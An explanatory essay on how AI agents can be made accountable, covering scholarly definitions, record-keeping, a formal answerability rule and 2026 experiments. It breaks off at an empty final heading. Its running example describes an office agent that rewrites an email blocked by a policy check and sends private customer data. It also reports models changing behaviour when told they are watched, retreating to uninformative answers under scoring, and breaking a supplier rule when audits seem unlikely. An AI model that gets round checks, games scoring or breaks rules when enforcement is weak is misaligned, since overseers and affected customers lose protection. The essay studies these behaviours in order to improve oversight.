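# Accountability of AI agents: giving an account of actions before, during and after they happen

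## What it is to be accountable

Accountability is a relation between two parties in which one must explain and justify its conduct to the other, who may ask questions, judge the answers and attach consequences. The idea grew out of bookkeeping and government, and most of the scholarship on it concerns ministers, civil servants and public agencies. It is now also relevant to AI agents, which are software that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions. Today an agent is usually a language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text, with access to tools such as a file reader, a payment system or an email account. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a simple document agent at a firm that may read a single folder, summarise it and email documents. Its settings let it write to any email domain, although its task involves only one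 outside lawyer.

*Auditable Agents* (2026), a paper on what an audit of AI agents requires, gives an invented but ordinary example. An office agent reads customer records and drafts an email to someone outside the company. A policy check, which compares outgoing messages with the company's rules, blocks the draft. The agent changes the text and tries again, obtains a person's approval, and sends the email. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed private data. Somebody ought to tell the recipient what happened and why, but it is not obvious who should do so or what a good answer would contain.

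### The relation

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens proposed a narrow conception for the study of public bodies, and many writers on AI have since borrowed it.

For Bovens, a relation counts as accountability when it has seven features: (1) it holds between an account-giver and an account-taker (Bovens writes "actor" and "forum"); (2) the account-giver is obliged (3) to explain and justify (4) its own conduct; (5) the account-taker can ask questions and (6) pass judgement; and (7) the account-giver may face consequences. If the company in the email case responded to the complaint by posting a general statement about its careful use of AI, the response would lack nearly all of these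 features, because the statement would address nobody in particular, the company would be free not to make it, and no one could question it.

Scholars disagree about the last feature, the possibility of consequences. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, even if none follow, because this distinguishes calling someone to account from receiving information that commits nobody to anything. He avoids the word "sanction" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress for people, and because account-takers sometimes reward good conduct. The consequences can also come from someone other than the account-taker, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

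The account-taker need not be the account-giver's employer. It can also be a court or a professional body. So an account-giver may have to justify one act to several account-takers with different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. In the email case, a manager might ask whether the agent followed company policy, while a privacy regulator would ask whether the disclosure was lawful, and the agent could have followed the policy and still broken the law.

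Who gives the account is less settled. Bovens had officials and organisations in mind. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) apply the definition to AI in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, and they also expect people and organisations to give the account, namely developers, manufacturers, deployers and users. Cranefield and Oren ask what it would take for the software itself to give it. Of the seven features, only the seventh might decide between these approaches, because it is hard to say what a consequence for a program would be.

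People also use "accountable" as praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), Bovens distinguishes this use, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism, the arrangement by which one party can call another to account. Accountability here means the mechanism. An agent that volunteered its mistakes in every message would show something like the virtue, but the mechanism would be missing if nobody had the standing to question it or do anything about its answers.

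Schillemans (2013), in *The Public Accountability Review*, reviewed 210 papers from 40 journals in six disciplines. Only about half (53%) defined accountability, and roughly three quarters of those stayed within what Schillemans calls a minimal consensus: accountability means giving answers to others with a legitimate claim; it is a relation, and concerns those who perform tasks for others; it concerns past behaviour; and it has distinct phases. This is more agreement than the field's reputation suggests, but more than half of the papers came from journals of public administration and European governance, so the agreement is mainly about governments. The consensus also fits the email case a little awkwardly, because the agent was not performing a task for the recipient who complained. Bovens's definition fits better, since it allows outsiders such as courts to receive the account.

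### Two senses of "account"

In 1085, William I of England required the property holders in his realm to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents assessed and listed the results in the Domesday Books. Bovens traces the word "accountability" to that practice and to the half-yearly audits that the Norman kings built on it. The direction has since reversed, and citizens now demand accounts from authorities.

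In one sense, an account is a set of books. A steward runs an estate for its owner, and an auditor checks the steward's figures against clear standards. Drawing on the political scientists Patricia Day and Rudolf Klein, Cranefield and Oren compare this with a practice from ancient Athens. Ten times a year, elected officials had to defend their actions before the assembly, which then voted on whether it still had confidence in them. Those who lost the vote could face a jury, and the penalties included exile and death. The standards themselves were open to argument, so accurate figures were not enough, and officials had to persuade the assembly that their conduct was right.

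Athenian officials also had to show their financial accounts. Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution* mentions ten auditors to whom everyone who had held any office had to submit accounts. It also describes auditors whom the Council chose by lot from its own members to check the magistrates' accounts every prytany, a tenth of the year. An official could pass the audit and still fail to convince the assembly.

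Both kinds of account have a place in the email case. The books would show which customer records the agent read, what the policy check rejected, how the second draft differed from the first, who approved it and what went out. Each of these entries is either true or false. The defence would need to include reasons why the agent needed those records, reasons to think the new wording met the objection, and reasons why one person's approval was enough. An act can be indefensible even if the record of it is complete. A good defence can also rest on a false record, and this risk deserves some weight with language models because they produce plausible reasons very easily.

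### From information to remedy

Schillemans divides the accountability process into an information phase, a debating phase and a judgement phase. Before these begin, someone has to decide to ask for an account. Cranefield and Oren give the example of a taxi driver who estimates 20 to 30 minutes to the airport. A passenger who arrives in 25 minutes has no complaint, even if 20 was possible, because the driver only has to perform adequately. If the taxi arrives 31 minutes late, the driver has something to answer for. Whether the passenger pursues it depends on the cost of doing so and on whether they missed an expensive flight.

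In the information phase, the account-giver reports what it did. Debate begins when the account-taker finds the report inadequate. The account-taker may ask why the agent tried again after the policy check stopped it instead of asking for help, or whether the person who approved the email saw the customer records or only the finished text. The answers may raise further questions or change what the dispute is about. Finally, the account-taker judges the conduct and decides what should follow.

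Schillemans describes that last step in terms of sanctions. The range is wider, and Cranefield and Oren take their list of remedies from work on children's rights. Elizabeth Gibbons (2015), in *Accountability for Children's Rights*, a UNICEF working paper, distinguishes four:

- Redress puts the failure right or supplies an equivalent. A health service restores a mobile vaccination round that it had cut.
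- Sanctioning falls on whoever was at fault, and runs from an official apology through dismissal to prosecution.
- Compensation is money for harm, for instance to people who fell ill because vaccines were lacking.
- Guarantees of non-repetition change the conditions that allowed the failure, through new law, training, monitoring or full public disclosure of the truth.

A single judgement can provide redress and also require changes to prevent the problem from recurring. In 2007 residents of a Buenos Aires shantytown sued the city after it stopped sending water in by truck. The court ordered the city to bring back the trucks and start improving the piped network. Gibbons also describes a residents' alliance in Kenya that published a scorecard on water quality in 2005, in which 81 per cent of people said that they boiled their water before drinking it. Three years later those involved were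 still analysing the results. Gibbons takes this as an example of how people lose faith in the exercise when redress does not arrive.

A remedy does not require fault. Cranefield and Oren point out that a tribunal may clear a contractor who followed every safety rule and still recommend new rules. The email case could end the same way if the agent and the approver both followed company policy and the policy was bad. Redress would be partial at best because the recipient has already read the data, though the people whose data it was might receive compensation. The company could sanction the agent by removing its access to email, but that looks more like a guarantee of non-repetition than a punishment.

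### Neighbouring terms

Of the several words often used in place of accountability, answerability is the closest in meaning. It is the duty to answer questions about one's conduct, within an agreed scope, when a party with the right to ask does so. In *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos report the political scientist Jonathan Fox's view that answerability without consequences is only "soft" accountability, and that "hard" accountability adds sanctions or something like them. A help desk that must reply to every question about the email, but whose replies can have no consequences, is accountable only in the soft sense.

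Responsibility has two meanings. The forward-looking one is having a task to see to. An employee whose job is to approve outgoing mail has that responsibility before the agent drafts anything. The backward-looking one is having brought about an outcome. Cranefield and colleagues give an example from Melvin Dubnick, a scholar of public administration. Someone on a bus stands, leaving the seat between two strangers empty, and the strangers start talking and later marry. The person who stood was in a way responsible for the marriage, but nobody will demand an explanation, which shows that causing something is not enough to make anyone accountable for it.

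Liability is legal responsibility, with penalties for breaking the rules. Kowald and colleagues treat it as part of accountability. That seems hasty under Bovens's definition, because a company can pay a fine over the email without explaining itself to anyone.

Transparency makes information available. Bovens regards it as a very important prerequisite for accountability but not an instance of it, because no particular account-taker has to examine the information. If the company published everything the agent did that day, the recipient could read it all and still have no right to ask about any of it. Explainability needs separate treatment because it is a property of a system, not a relation between parties. Control is broader than accountability, which Bovens counts as one form of control among many. Other forms include orders, budgets and blocked emails. When the policy check stopped the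 first draft, it controlled the agent without requiring it to give reasons.

### Looking back, preparing ahead

Scholars largely agree that accountability comes after the conduct, because an account is an account of something done. Schillemans includes "retrospective" in the minimal consensus, Bovens calls accountability retrospective by nature, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* places it "basically" after the event, even where the account-taker watches the conduct as it happens. If a company asks its customers beforehand what they would like an agent to do, that is valuable consultation, but there is no conduct yet to justify.

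The same literature also describes parts of accountability that come before the act. Bovens notes that accountability also works by prevention and anticipation, and that a parliament may make ministers defend their position before they leave for a meeting in Brussels. The list of elements that Gibbons uses begins with setting a standard, which has to exist before anyone can fall short of it. Gibbons also cites a district of Zimbabwe where corruption in rural schools reportedly fell once the school authorities realised they were being watched and would have to explain themselves. The evidence there is thin, but the mechanism is familiar, since people who expect questions behave differently and keep records.

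An official and their colleagues can remember much of a meeting even if nobody prepared to account for it. An AI agent may retain nothing of a task once it is over, unless someone has set up the agent or the software around it to retain information. Cranefield and Oren therefore spread the demands of accountability over the whole task. Before it starts, the agent may have to choose a plan that includes record-keeping or that others recognise as good practice. While it works, it has to decide what to store: the circumstances at each decision, the options it considered, what it chose and why, and what resulted. Others question it about its actions afterwards.

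In the email case, the account that can be given depends on which records existed by the time of the complaint. If nobody kept the first draft, no one can show what the policy check flagged, or whether the new wording removed the problem or only disguised it. If the record of approval omits what the approver saw, no one can tell whether the approval covered the private data. *Auditable Agents* states more generally that an auditor cannot decide whether conduct complied with a policy when a required part of the record is missing. Some gaps are in the conduct as well as in the record. The policy in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* requires a person to authorise certain emails through a formal grant that names the recipient and the attachment. One email in the paper's constructed log has a confirmation from the agent's chat window but names no grant. Issuing a grant afterwards would not meet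 the policy, which requires authorisation before the email is sent.

Accountability is retrospective, but an account-giver that made no preparations and kept no records has no account to give when questioned. We can follow Bovens and treat this earlier work as analytically separate from accountability itself, though it must still be done, whether by the agent, the people and organisations that use it, or the software that records its actions.

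## The view that an agent should answer for its own actions

Cranefield and Oren propose that the agent itself should do this preparation and later give the account. They observe that most computer scientists treat AI systems as objects of accountability, whose behaviour people must track, justify and restrain. Under their proposal, the agent would work out whom it must answer to and what information it must keep to do so. It would answer people and other agents, question other agents, and change how it works as a result.

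In the email case, a company that treats its agent as an object waits for the complaint, reads the log and writes to the recipient. When the policy check blocked its draft, an agent that took part in accounting for its actions would recognize that somebody might later ask why it tried again, so it would keep the first draft. When the complaint arrived, the recipient (or more likely a privacy officer) could question the agent about that email.

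### Why the agent and not only its makers

The argument is mainly about open systems, in which agents with different owners, goals and rules have to work together. In a closed system, one designer can settle in advance who reports what to whom. Cranefield and Oren discuss a series of such designs by Matteo Baldoni and colleagues, in which an agent joins an organisation by taking on a role, answers only for goals it has explicitly accepted, and may state what resources it needs. If it asks for too little and then fails, it has to answer for the failure, because by stating its needs it declared the goal possible. This rule works as long as the agents share a view of the task and a list of events is a sufficient account. When two firms' agents deal with each other, neither designer can foresee which questions will come up, and a fixed report may not cover them.

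Cranefield and Oren build on two earlier accounts. Virginia Dignum, who writes on responsible AI, describes accountability as "the need to explain and justify one's decisions and actions" to partners, users and others who deal with the system. On this view, the system must weigh moral values and social norms when it decides, and refer to them when it explains itself. Dignum applies a separate principle, responsibility, to the developers and the organisations that use the system, so the agent's obligations are in addition to theirs.

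Amit Chopra and Munindar Singh define accountability in terms of expectations. They say it concerns "how principals ought to act in each other's eyes", where the principals are the parties to a relationship. Cranefield and colleagues repeat two of their examples: someone who accepts a meeting invitation is accountable for attending, and a food company is accountable to its regulator for keeping tracking information and providing it on demand. In both cases, the parties know what they owe each other before anything goes wrong. Cranefield and Oren accept this view but consider it incomplete, because questioning starts when an expectation is broken.

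Proponents of this view expect agents that answer for their actions to behave better and learn faster. A rational agent should put more effort into goals it will have to answer for, and giving an account also lets it show that a failure was outside its control. Other agents can learn from the exchange what people expect of them. This learning would be useful even if nobody could punish a program. The claim about effort is weaker because it assumes that the agent has something to lose.

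Accountability also has a known drawback: the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen found that people who expect to answer for their decisions become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. Cranefield and Oren reply that a rational agent designed to reason about accountability should not have this problem, though a system with human biases built into it might. Language models learn from human writing, so most of the agents now in use could have such biases.

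### Five properties

In 2018 Cranefield and colleagues set out what an agent would need to answer for its own actions. They had in mind belief-desire-intention agents, an older kind of software that stores its beliefs, goals and plans as explicit data that a programmer can inspect. They require every accountable agent to have four properties, and agents whose actions affect people to have a fifth.

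An **expectation-aware** agent recognises when a rule or promise has led others to expect something of it, and takes this into account when choosing what to do. It recognises that others expect it to answer questions, and it expects poor performance to lead to an inquiry and perhaps a sanction. Cranefield and colleagues think the next two properties probably depend on this one. This seems right, because an agent that does not foresee a question has no reason to keep the information it would need to answer it.

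An **answerable** agent can itself answer questions about its past decisions. The questions may come well after the decisions, so the agent has to store enough about its reasoning to answer them. Cranefield and colleagues define answerability in formal logic.

An **argumentative** agent can sustain a long exchange in which the other side challenges its beliefs, plans, rules and values, and it either defends them or gives way. It must also be able to respond to the other side's assertions, for example that a different plan would have been better. A privacy officer who asks why the office agent rewrote the blocked email will probably want to dispute the answer.

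A **meta-cognitive** agent can change its own way of reasoning in response to the outcome of the exchange. It might replace a plan, alter how it picks between plans or handles failures, or adopt a new rule. Cranefield and colleagues ask only that the agent make the changes the process requires, not that it watch its own mind, as the word usually suggests. A belief-desire-intention agent can do this by editing a stored plan, but it is less clear what to edit in a language model. An operator can change the model's instructions or add a note to its memory, but neither changes the trained model. If the office agent apologises and then rewrites the next blocked email in the same way, it lacks this property.

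A **value-aware** agent tracks how much different values matter to the people or organisation it serves, and uses this to make decisions. In the email case, it would have to know that the company puts customers' privacy above a quick reply.

These are requirements for a research programme, and in 2026 Cranefield and Oren still present the topic as a list of open problems. Sustaining an argument in ordinary English was a serious obstacle in 2018, but language models have made it the easiest part, although a fluent answer may not match what the agent did.

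### Before the act

An agent that expects to be questioned about its actions can choose a plan it will be able to defend. It can also say what it is about to do, which gives the people affected a chance to object.

Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019), in *Breaching the Future*, asked what people would want a house that acts on its own to tell them. They ran two focus groups of about 75 minutes each, with 32 participants in total, and showed them slides about a man called Donald. In the favourable version, Donald's house manages the heating, the groceries, the electricity bill and his health. In the other version, windows open for no visible reason, lights go out while he is using them, and the house sends his old car away for recycling and replaces it with an electric one. The participants liked the general idea and at first dismissed the faults as temporary. They objected once they began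 to imagine the system in their own homes.

The participants wanted to know what the house was doing, why, and on whose behalf. The last question mattered a good deal to them. One wondered whether the advice to replace the car came from a company that wanted to sell cars, and another whether the house would buy a spare part that suited the washing machine's manufacturer better than its owner. Few cared about the inner workings. One man pointed out that people live happily with gas boilers they do not understand, though another replied that they do understand the thermostat.

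They also wanted the account before or during the act, and an explanation after the car had gone would not have satisfied them. Bovens's definition differs in that the conduct comes before the account. The timing matters because Donald can refuse if the house tells him its plan for the car in advance, whereas by the next morning the car may already be scrap and he can ask for redress.

Participants could understand why the house did something and still find it unacceptable. It might open the windows for a clear reason when nobody is at home, or order chocolate and popcorn because a five-year-old asked for it. Timing also mattered. One participant said he would be angry if the house asked him about carrots as he came in with fifteen shopping bags. Announcing every step therefore does not make an agent more accountable, and people may stop listening. The agent has to speak while there is still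 a decision to make and someone able to make it.

The evidence is slight. Twenty of the participants were staff at the researchers' own university who took part in return for free pizza, the other twelve were visitors to a technology festival, and all of them responded to deliberately absurd scenarios. In this field "accountable" also tends to mean only "legible", and the study did not examine whether people wanted to cross-examine the house or impose consequences on it. But the three things participants asked for also apply easily to other agents. Before sending its second draft, the office agent could have said which customer details it was about to email to an outside address, why, and at which colleague's request. Such a statement also creates an expectation of the kind Chopra and Singh describe, and others can later judge the agent's actions against it.

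### While the agent works

During the task, the agent has to keep showing what it is doing and for whom, and decide what to record. Cranefield and Oren call the resulting record of its decisions a trace, and admit that nobody has a good test for whether a trace is complete enough.

The two sides may disagree about what is relevant. For example, the office agent might record which rule blocked its draft but not the time of day, and the privacy officer may then want to know whether the approver was still at work. It is also unclear how much detail the agent should record. Events outside the agent's control can make its information out of date, so somebody has to decide how often it should check them. If an agent works for several clients at once, a trace that answers one client's question may reveal another client's business. Cranefield and Oren suspect that there may be no provably correct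 choice. If so, organisations will have to set rules about what their agents keep.

All of this takes effort from the agent, and nobody may ever ask about what it did. A sensible agent would therefore keep a more detailed record of a payment than of a routine file search.

### After the act

When someone asks an agent to account for its actions, the whole trace is close to useless if they have only a few minutes to read it. Cranefield and Oren prefer that the agent pick out a shorter account suited to the question, which the agent and the person then refine in conversation. This is more helpful, but it also lets the agent choose what to leave out, so the person needs some way to find out what is missing.

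The exchange can be as informal as a manager asking an employee what happened, or as formal as a tribunal with minutes. It would include "why" questions about what the agent did and "what if" questions about what it would have done with different information or under a different rule. The person then reaches a judgement, ideally consistent with earlier cases, and may require a remedy.

Cranefield and Oren illustrate the whole process with an invented earthquake. Several countries have sent robots and drones to help, and a human operator supervises them. The machines map the area from the air, clear debris, carry supplies and rescue casualties.

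A supply robot and a rescue robot are heading for the same zone by a narrow route, and the supply robot is in the way. Rescue matters more, so the supply robot agrees to take another route, which should delay it by an hour. On the new route it meets an obstacle that is not on the map. A debris robot has to leave its own work to clear it, the supplies arrive several hours late, and the wounded get much worse.

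The operator asks for an account, and the supply robot produces its path plan. This explains very little, so the operator asks why it did not take the direct route. It replies that the rescue robot was there. The operator asks the rescue robot what it was doing and accepts that it was on a high-priority rescue. The operator then asks the supply robot about the delay, and it describes the obstacle. Asked why it did not request a special mapping flight, the supply robot cites its rule that it may request one only if its mission has a priority above 5 and its map is at least a day old. The mission met the first condition, but the map was only two hours old.

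The robot had followed its rule, but the rule was wrong for an earthquake, where the ground changes by the hour. The operator lowers the limit from a day to an hour for all the robots; under the new limit, the supply robot would have asked for a flight. The operator also sends a large delivery drone to the wounded at once and postpones the mapping drones' maintenance checks so they can fly more often for a week.

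The next day the temperature drops sharply, and a mapping drone falls with a flat battery. This time the operator's supervisor asks the questions, and both the drone and the operator have to answer. The drone's battery check had ignored temperature, probably because the drone came from a warm country. The operator sends all the drones a battery curve that accounts for temperature and requires them to use it before each flight.

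A few days later, several mapping drones stop working. The supervisor traces the failures to maintenance that the operator had postponed as part of the remedy for the late supplies. The operator had not consulted a maintenance technician. From then on, anyone who wants to reduce maintenance has to consult one first.

The story is invented, and its robots remember everything, tell the truth and answer exactly what the operator asks, so it is not evidence that the process would work with real agents. It does show why Cranefield and Oren want a dialogue. The path plan, which an automatic report would probably have contained, did not reveal the faulty rule, and the operator found it only by asking one question after another. Finding the rule would not have helped unless the machines could also accept new ones. The process also extended to the human operator, whose well-meant order grounded the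 drones.

Each remedy in the story adds work. Cranefield and Oren note that perhaps only the drones from warm countries needed the new battery check. They compare the danger to what happens in universities, where academics complain that they must submit more and more documents for approval because somebody once made a mistake. A remedy for one agent's failure can easily become a permanent burden on all agents, and with software it takes very little effort to send a new rule to everyone.

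### Good enough

An agent has to meet a standard lower than perfection, just as the taxi driver only had to keep to the estimate, not find the fastest route. Cranefield and Oren draw on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means looking for an option that meets a threshold rather than the best one. Commercial contracts often set such a threshold. A service agreement, for example, usually states the minimum that the provider must deliver.

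A threshold makes sense for accountability because people and agents both act on incomplete information, so almost any decision looks suboptimal afterwards. If that were enough to trigger an inquiry, almost every decision would lead to one. The supply robot's detour, for example, was reasonable when the robot chose it, although it was a poor choice in hindsight.

A threshold is harder to set when there are several criteria. A taxi ride should be punctual, safe and cheap, and a driver can improve one of these at the expense of another. The passenger may also have based the threshold on a belief about traffic that the driver knows is wrong. Thresholds should also change as people learn what an agent can do. If an agent books 99 out of 100 flights correctly, a threshold of 90 will soon seem too low.

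Bad luck needs separate treatment, since an agent that could always blame chance would never have to answer for anything. Cranefield and Oren give the example of city councils dealing with floods. A council may maintain its storm drains to cope with rain that falls once in 20 years, but not with rain that falls once in 100. If the rarer storm comes, the council can defend itself by showing that other cities maintain their drains to the same standard. An account-giver can thus appeal to best practice as well as to the outcome.

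There is not yet much settled practice of this kind for AI agents. Cranefield and Oren leave open whether best practice is just a set of rules or must also include evidence for them, and how it changes when a visible failure discredits it. Until there are better answers, "everyone configures their agents like this" is a weak defence, because everyone may have copied the same default settings.

### Whether expecting questions improves conduct

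Much of the case depends on the empirical claim that an agent will act better if it expects to answer for its actions. Psychologists have tested the same claim on people for decades. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability can weaken or amplify biases in judgement.

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) gives examples of how accountability can improve or worsen judgment. It has made people's probability estimates more accurate and made them take contrary evidence more seriously. It has also made people defensive, so they put more into a failing course of action because of what they had already spent. In other experiments, it led them to avoid risk indiscriminately or to give weight to nearly useless information.

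Part of the difference comes from when people learn that they will have to answer, and to whom. A 1989 experiment, *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, tested a model in which people who have not yet committed themselves drift towards their audience's view if they know it, since that takes the least effort. If they do not know it, they try to anticipate objections and so criticise their own reasoning. People who have already taken a position spend their effort defending it. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said the kind that helps is "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience", where people know before they decide that they will answer to someone they respect, whose views they do not know, and feel no pressure to justify what they have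 said or done before.

AI agents often work in the opposite conditions. Their instructions tell them what the person in charge wants, so they know their audience's views. The office agent also had a draft to defend by the time it reached the policy check. If language models respond as people do, warning an agent that the boss will review its work could lead it to try to please the boss. *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, found that accountability could have a similar effect on professionals, leading them to emphasize what was acceptable to the people they answered to over what was most accurate.

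It also matters whether people answer for how they decided (process) or for how things turned out (outcome). Three experiments in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that process accountability led to better judgements in relatively simple tasks, but not in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. In a study of forecasters, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), process accountability led people to share knowledge more effectively, and those who answered for both process and outcome forecast more accurately than those who answered for process alone.

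Outcome accountability and process accountability can both go wrong. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company Heinz whose bonuses required earnings to rise every year. The managers met this requirement by shifting shipment dates and paying early for services they had not received, at a cost to the company. Process accountability can become a ritual as people learn to look rigorous. An agent that answers only for its records could likewise keep perfect records while making bad decisions.

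The direct test would be to tell some AI agents before a task that a particular person will question them about it, tell others nothing, and compare what they do. No published experiment seems to have done this, though three studies from 2026 come close.

*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) reports on 100 debates among copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about whether AI is conscious. Depending on the debate, the instructions told the agents that researchers were monitoring and evaluating them, that an automated system was monitoring them, that an audience was present but would not evaluate them, or that nobody was monitoring them. Between the first and last rounds, the variety of words the agents used rose by about 24 to 25 per cent under human monitoring, 22 per cent under automated monitoring and 18 per cent with the passive audience. So telling a model who is observing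 it can change how it writes. The experiment did not measure whether the agents behaved any better.

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, come closer to conduct, because their task has a right answer. Somebody draws a coloured chip from one of two urns and reports the colour. The model has to state how likely the report is to be true. The reports are true 80 per cent of the time, which the model does not know, so 0.8 is the ideal answer, while 0.5 amounts to ignoring the report. Each session lasted twelve rounds. In some sessions nobody scored the answers. In others the program scored each one by

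$$s = 1 - (\hat{q} - x)^2,$$

where $\hat{q}$ is the stated probability and $x$ is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. In a third group of sessions the program gave scores and also revealed after each round whether the report had been true.

Scoring alone made most of the models worse. With no scoring, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model run at low reasoning effort, gave an average answer of 0.81, which was almost exactly right. When it was told that it would be scored but was never shown the truth, it answered 0.5 for all twelve rounds in nearly every session. This is understandable under the scoring rule, because an answer of 0.5 scores 0.75 whether the report is true or false, while an answer of 0.8 scores 0.84 on average but only 0.36 when the report is false. Choosing a guaranteed score over a higher expected one looks very much like the caution that March and Olsen describe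 in people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 also ignored most reports under scoring, while Claude Haiku 4.5 improved and Claude Opus 5 did not change.

When the program also revealed the truth, Luna's answers improved from 0.51 to 0.76 over the twelve rounds. The feedback helped, which fits the part of Cranefield and Oren's argument about learning and counts against the idea that expecting to be judged is enough by itself. However, the task is a guessing game, and the models did not have to explain themselves to anyone who could argue back.

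The experiment closest to an agent at work is in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), which put twelve language models in the role of a company's purchasing assistant and asked them to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the rule cost $2,400. The instructions either mentioned no penalty or gave one of three: an "unlikely" audit with a fine of $2,400, a "possible" audit with a fine of $4,800, or a "likely" audit with a fine of $7,200. A buyer who cared only about money would gain by breaking the rule unless the chance of an audit was at least 100, 50 or 33 per cent respectively.

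When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models obeyed every time. When the instructions mentioned an unlikely audit and a small fine, five models still obeyed every time, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell to 34 per cent and its Gemma 4 to 48 per cent. With a likely audit and a large fine, Gemini returned to 100 per cent. Okamoto and colleagues ran each combination only 25 times, which leaves a margin of about ten points either way, but Gemini's fall is far larger. They compare this fall with a well-known study of day-care centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after a fine was introduced, because they saw it as a price.

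This counts against the simple claim that any prospect of scrutiny improves conduct, because a weak prospect of scrutiny made some agents behave worse than no prospect of it. However, the experiment changes the chance of an audit and the size of the fine together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. The fine would also fall on the company, and nobody told the agent that it would have to justify its choice. The experiment tests how agents act when they expect enforcement, and they might act differently if they expected to have to explain themselves.

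Other parts of the experiment give more support to Cranefield and Oren, who expect agents to learn from seeing others answer for their conduct. When the fine was small and the instructions merely described the rule, news that another company had been fined raised compliance from 8 to 92 per cent in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12 to 80 per cent in Gemini. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance in some models. Okamoto and colleagues also asked agents neutrally to double-check the recommendations they had made. Agents that had chosen a certified supplier kept to their choice 80 to 100 per cent of the time, and agents that had broken the rule often corrected themselves. The exception was GLM 4.7 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which tended to keep its violations and abandon some of its compliant choices.

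## A formal definition of answerability, worked through

Answerability is the only one of the five properties that Cranefield and colleagues put into formal logic. They treat it as an obligation that comes into force when somebody asks a question. With their notation slightly simplified, it reads:

$$\text{answerable}(g,k,L,S,\delta,r)\equiv\forall q\,\big[\text{asked}(k,g,q)\wedge\text{in scope}(q,L,S)\rightarrow O\big(\text{valid reply}(g,k,q,S,\delta)<\text{now}+r\big)\big]$$

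In words, if the account-taker $k$ asks the account-giver $g$ any question $q$ in the agreed language and scope, then $g$ must send a valid reply within time $r$, drawing on its trace over the last $\delta$ units of time. The letter $O$ stands for an obligation, and the deadline runs from the moment of the question. Here are some invented values for the email case:

| Symbol | Meaning | Email case |
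|---|---|---|
| $g$ | account-giver | the office agent |
| $k$ | account-taker | the company's privacy officer |
| $L$ | language for questions | plain questions about what happened and why |
| $S$ | scope of questions | customer data |
| $\delta$ | period the questions can cover | 30 days |
| $r$ | time allowed for a reply | 24 hours |

The two sides may agree on the language and scope, or someone may impose them. The scope might be limited to certain kinds of goal, or to what the agent did in a certain role.

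The trace has to cover failed actions and plans as well as the options the agent considered. Cranefield and colleagues treat it as a set of facts. Let $\tau$ be the facts from the last $\delta$ units of time that are within the scope and relevant to the question. A question $q$ is a statement with a blank, and an answer $\sigma$ fills the blank. $\tau\models\sigma(q)$ means that the facts in $\tau$ establish the completed statement.

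### Valid and invalid replies

A reply can be valid in two ways. If no $\sigma$ exists for which $\tau\models\sigma(q)$, the agent may reply that it has no answer. Otherwise, it must give an answer together with a set of reasons $R$ taken from the trace, such that

$$\tau\models\sigma(q),\qquad \tau=R\;\dot\cup\;\text{rest},\qquad \text{rest}\not\models\sigma(q).$$

The answer must be correct according to the trace, and without the reasons, the remaining facts must not be enough to establish it.

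Suppose the private data in the email belonged to a customer called Ms Okafor, and that the relevant part of the trace contains six facts:

1. The agent read Ms Okafor's record, which includes her home address and phone number.
2. The first draft contained both.
3. The policy check blocked the first draft.
4. The second draft contained the address but not the phone number.
5. A colleague approved the second draft.
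6. The agent sent the second draft to someone outside the company.

At nine on Tuesday morning, the privacy officer asks which of Ms Okafor's details the agent sent outside the company. The reply "Her home address" is valid if it gives facts 4 and 6 as reasons and arrives by nine on Wednesday morning. Without those two facts, the trace would show that the agent had read the address and once put it in a draft, but not that the address left the company.

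"Her home address, because I had read her record" is invalid. The answer is right and the reason is true, but the other five facts establish the answer without that reason. "No answer" would also be invalid, because the trace contains an answer.

The officer then asks which of Ms Okafor's details the colleague saw before approving the email. If the agent never had that information, "no answer" is valid. Finally, the officer asks why the agent went to that colleague and not to a manager. The officer has good reason to ask, but the question concerns staff, not customer data, so it is out of scope and the agent does not have to reply.

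### What the agent may leave unrecorded

In this definition, $\tau$ comes from the agent's full reasoning, whether or not the agent stored it. An agent that knew what the approver saw and then deleted the information could not validly reply "no answer". It does not have to store everything, however. Cranefield and colleagues use a projection function $f_S$, which reduces the trace to the part that the agent keeps for scope $S$, and require that

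$$\forall q\text{ in scope},\ \forall\tau,\ \forall\sigma:\quad \tau\models\sigma(q)\iff f_S(\tau)\models\sigma(q).$$

The account-taker must be able to get the same answer from the stored record as from the full trace, for every question they are entitled to ask. The office agent could therefore discard the details of how it chose a font or looked up a colleague's calendar, but it must keep the first draft, because the officer may ask which customer details were in it.

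The condition covers every trace the agent might produce, so the designer has to choose $f_S$ before knowing what will go wrong. It also requires that the stored record neither lose answers nor create new ones. For example, if the agent dropped fact 6 and its software treated any event missing from the record as one that never happened, the record would support the answer that nothing had left the company.

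### Where the definition gives odd results

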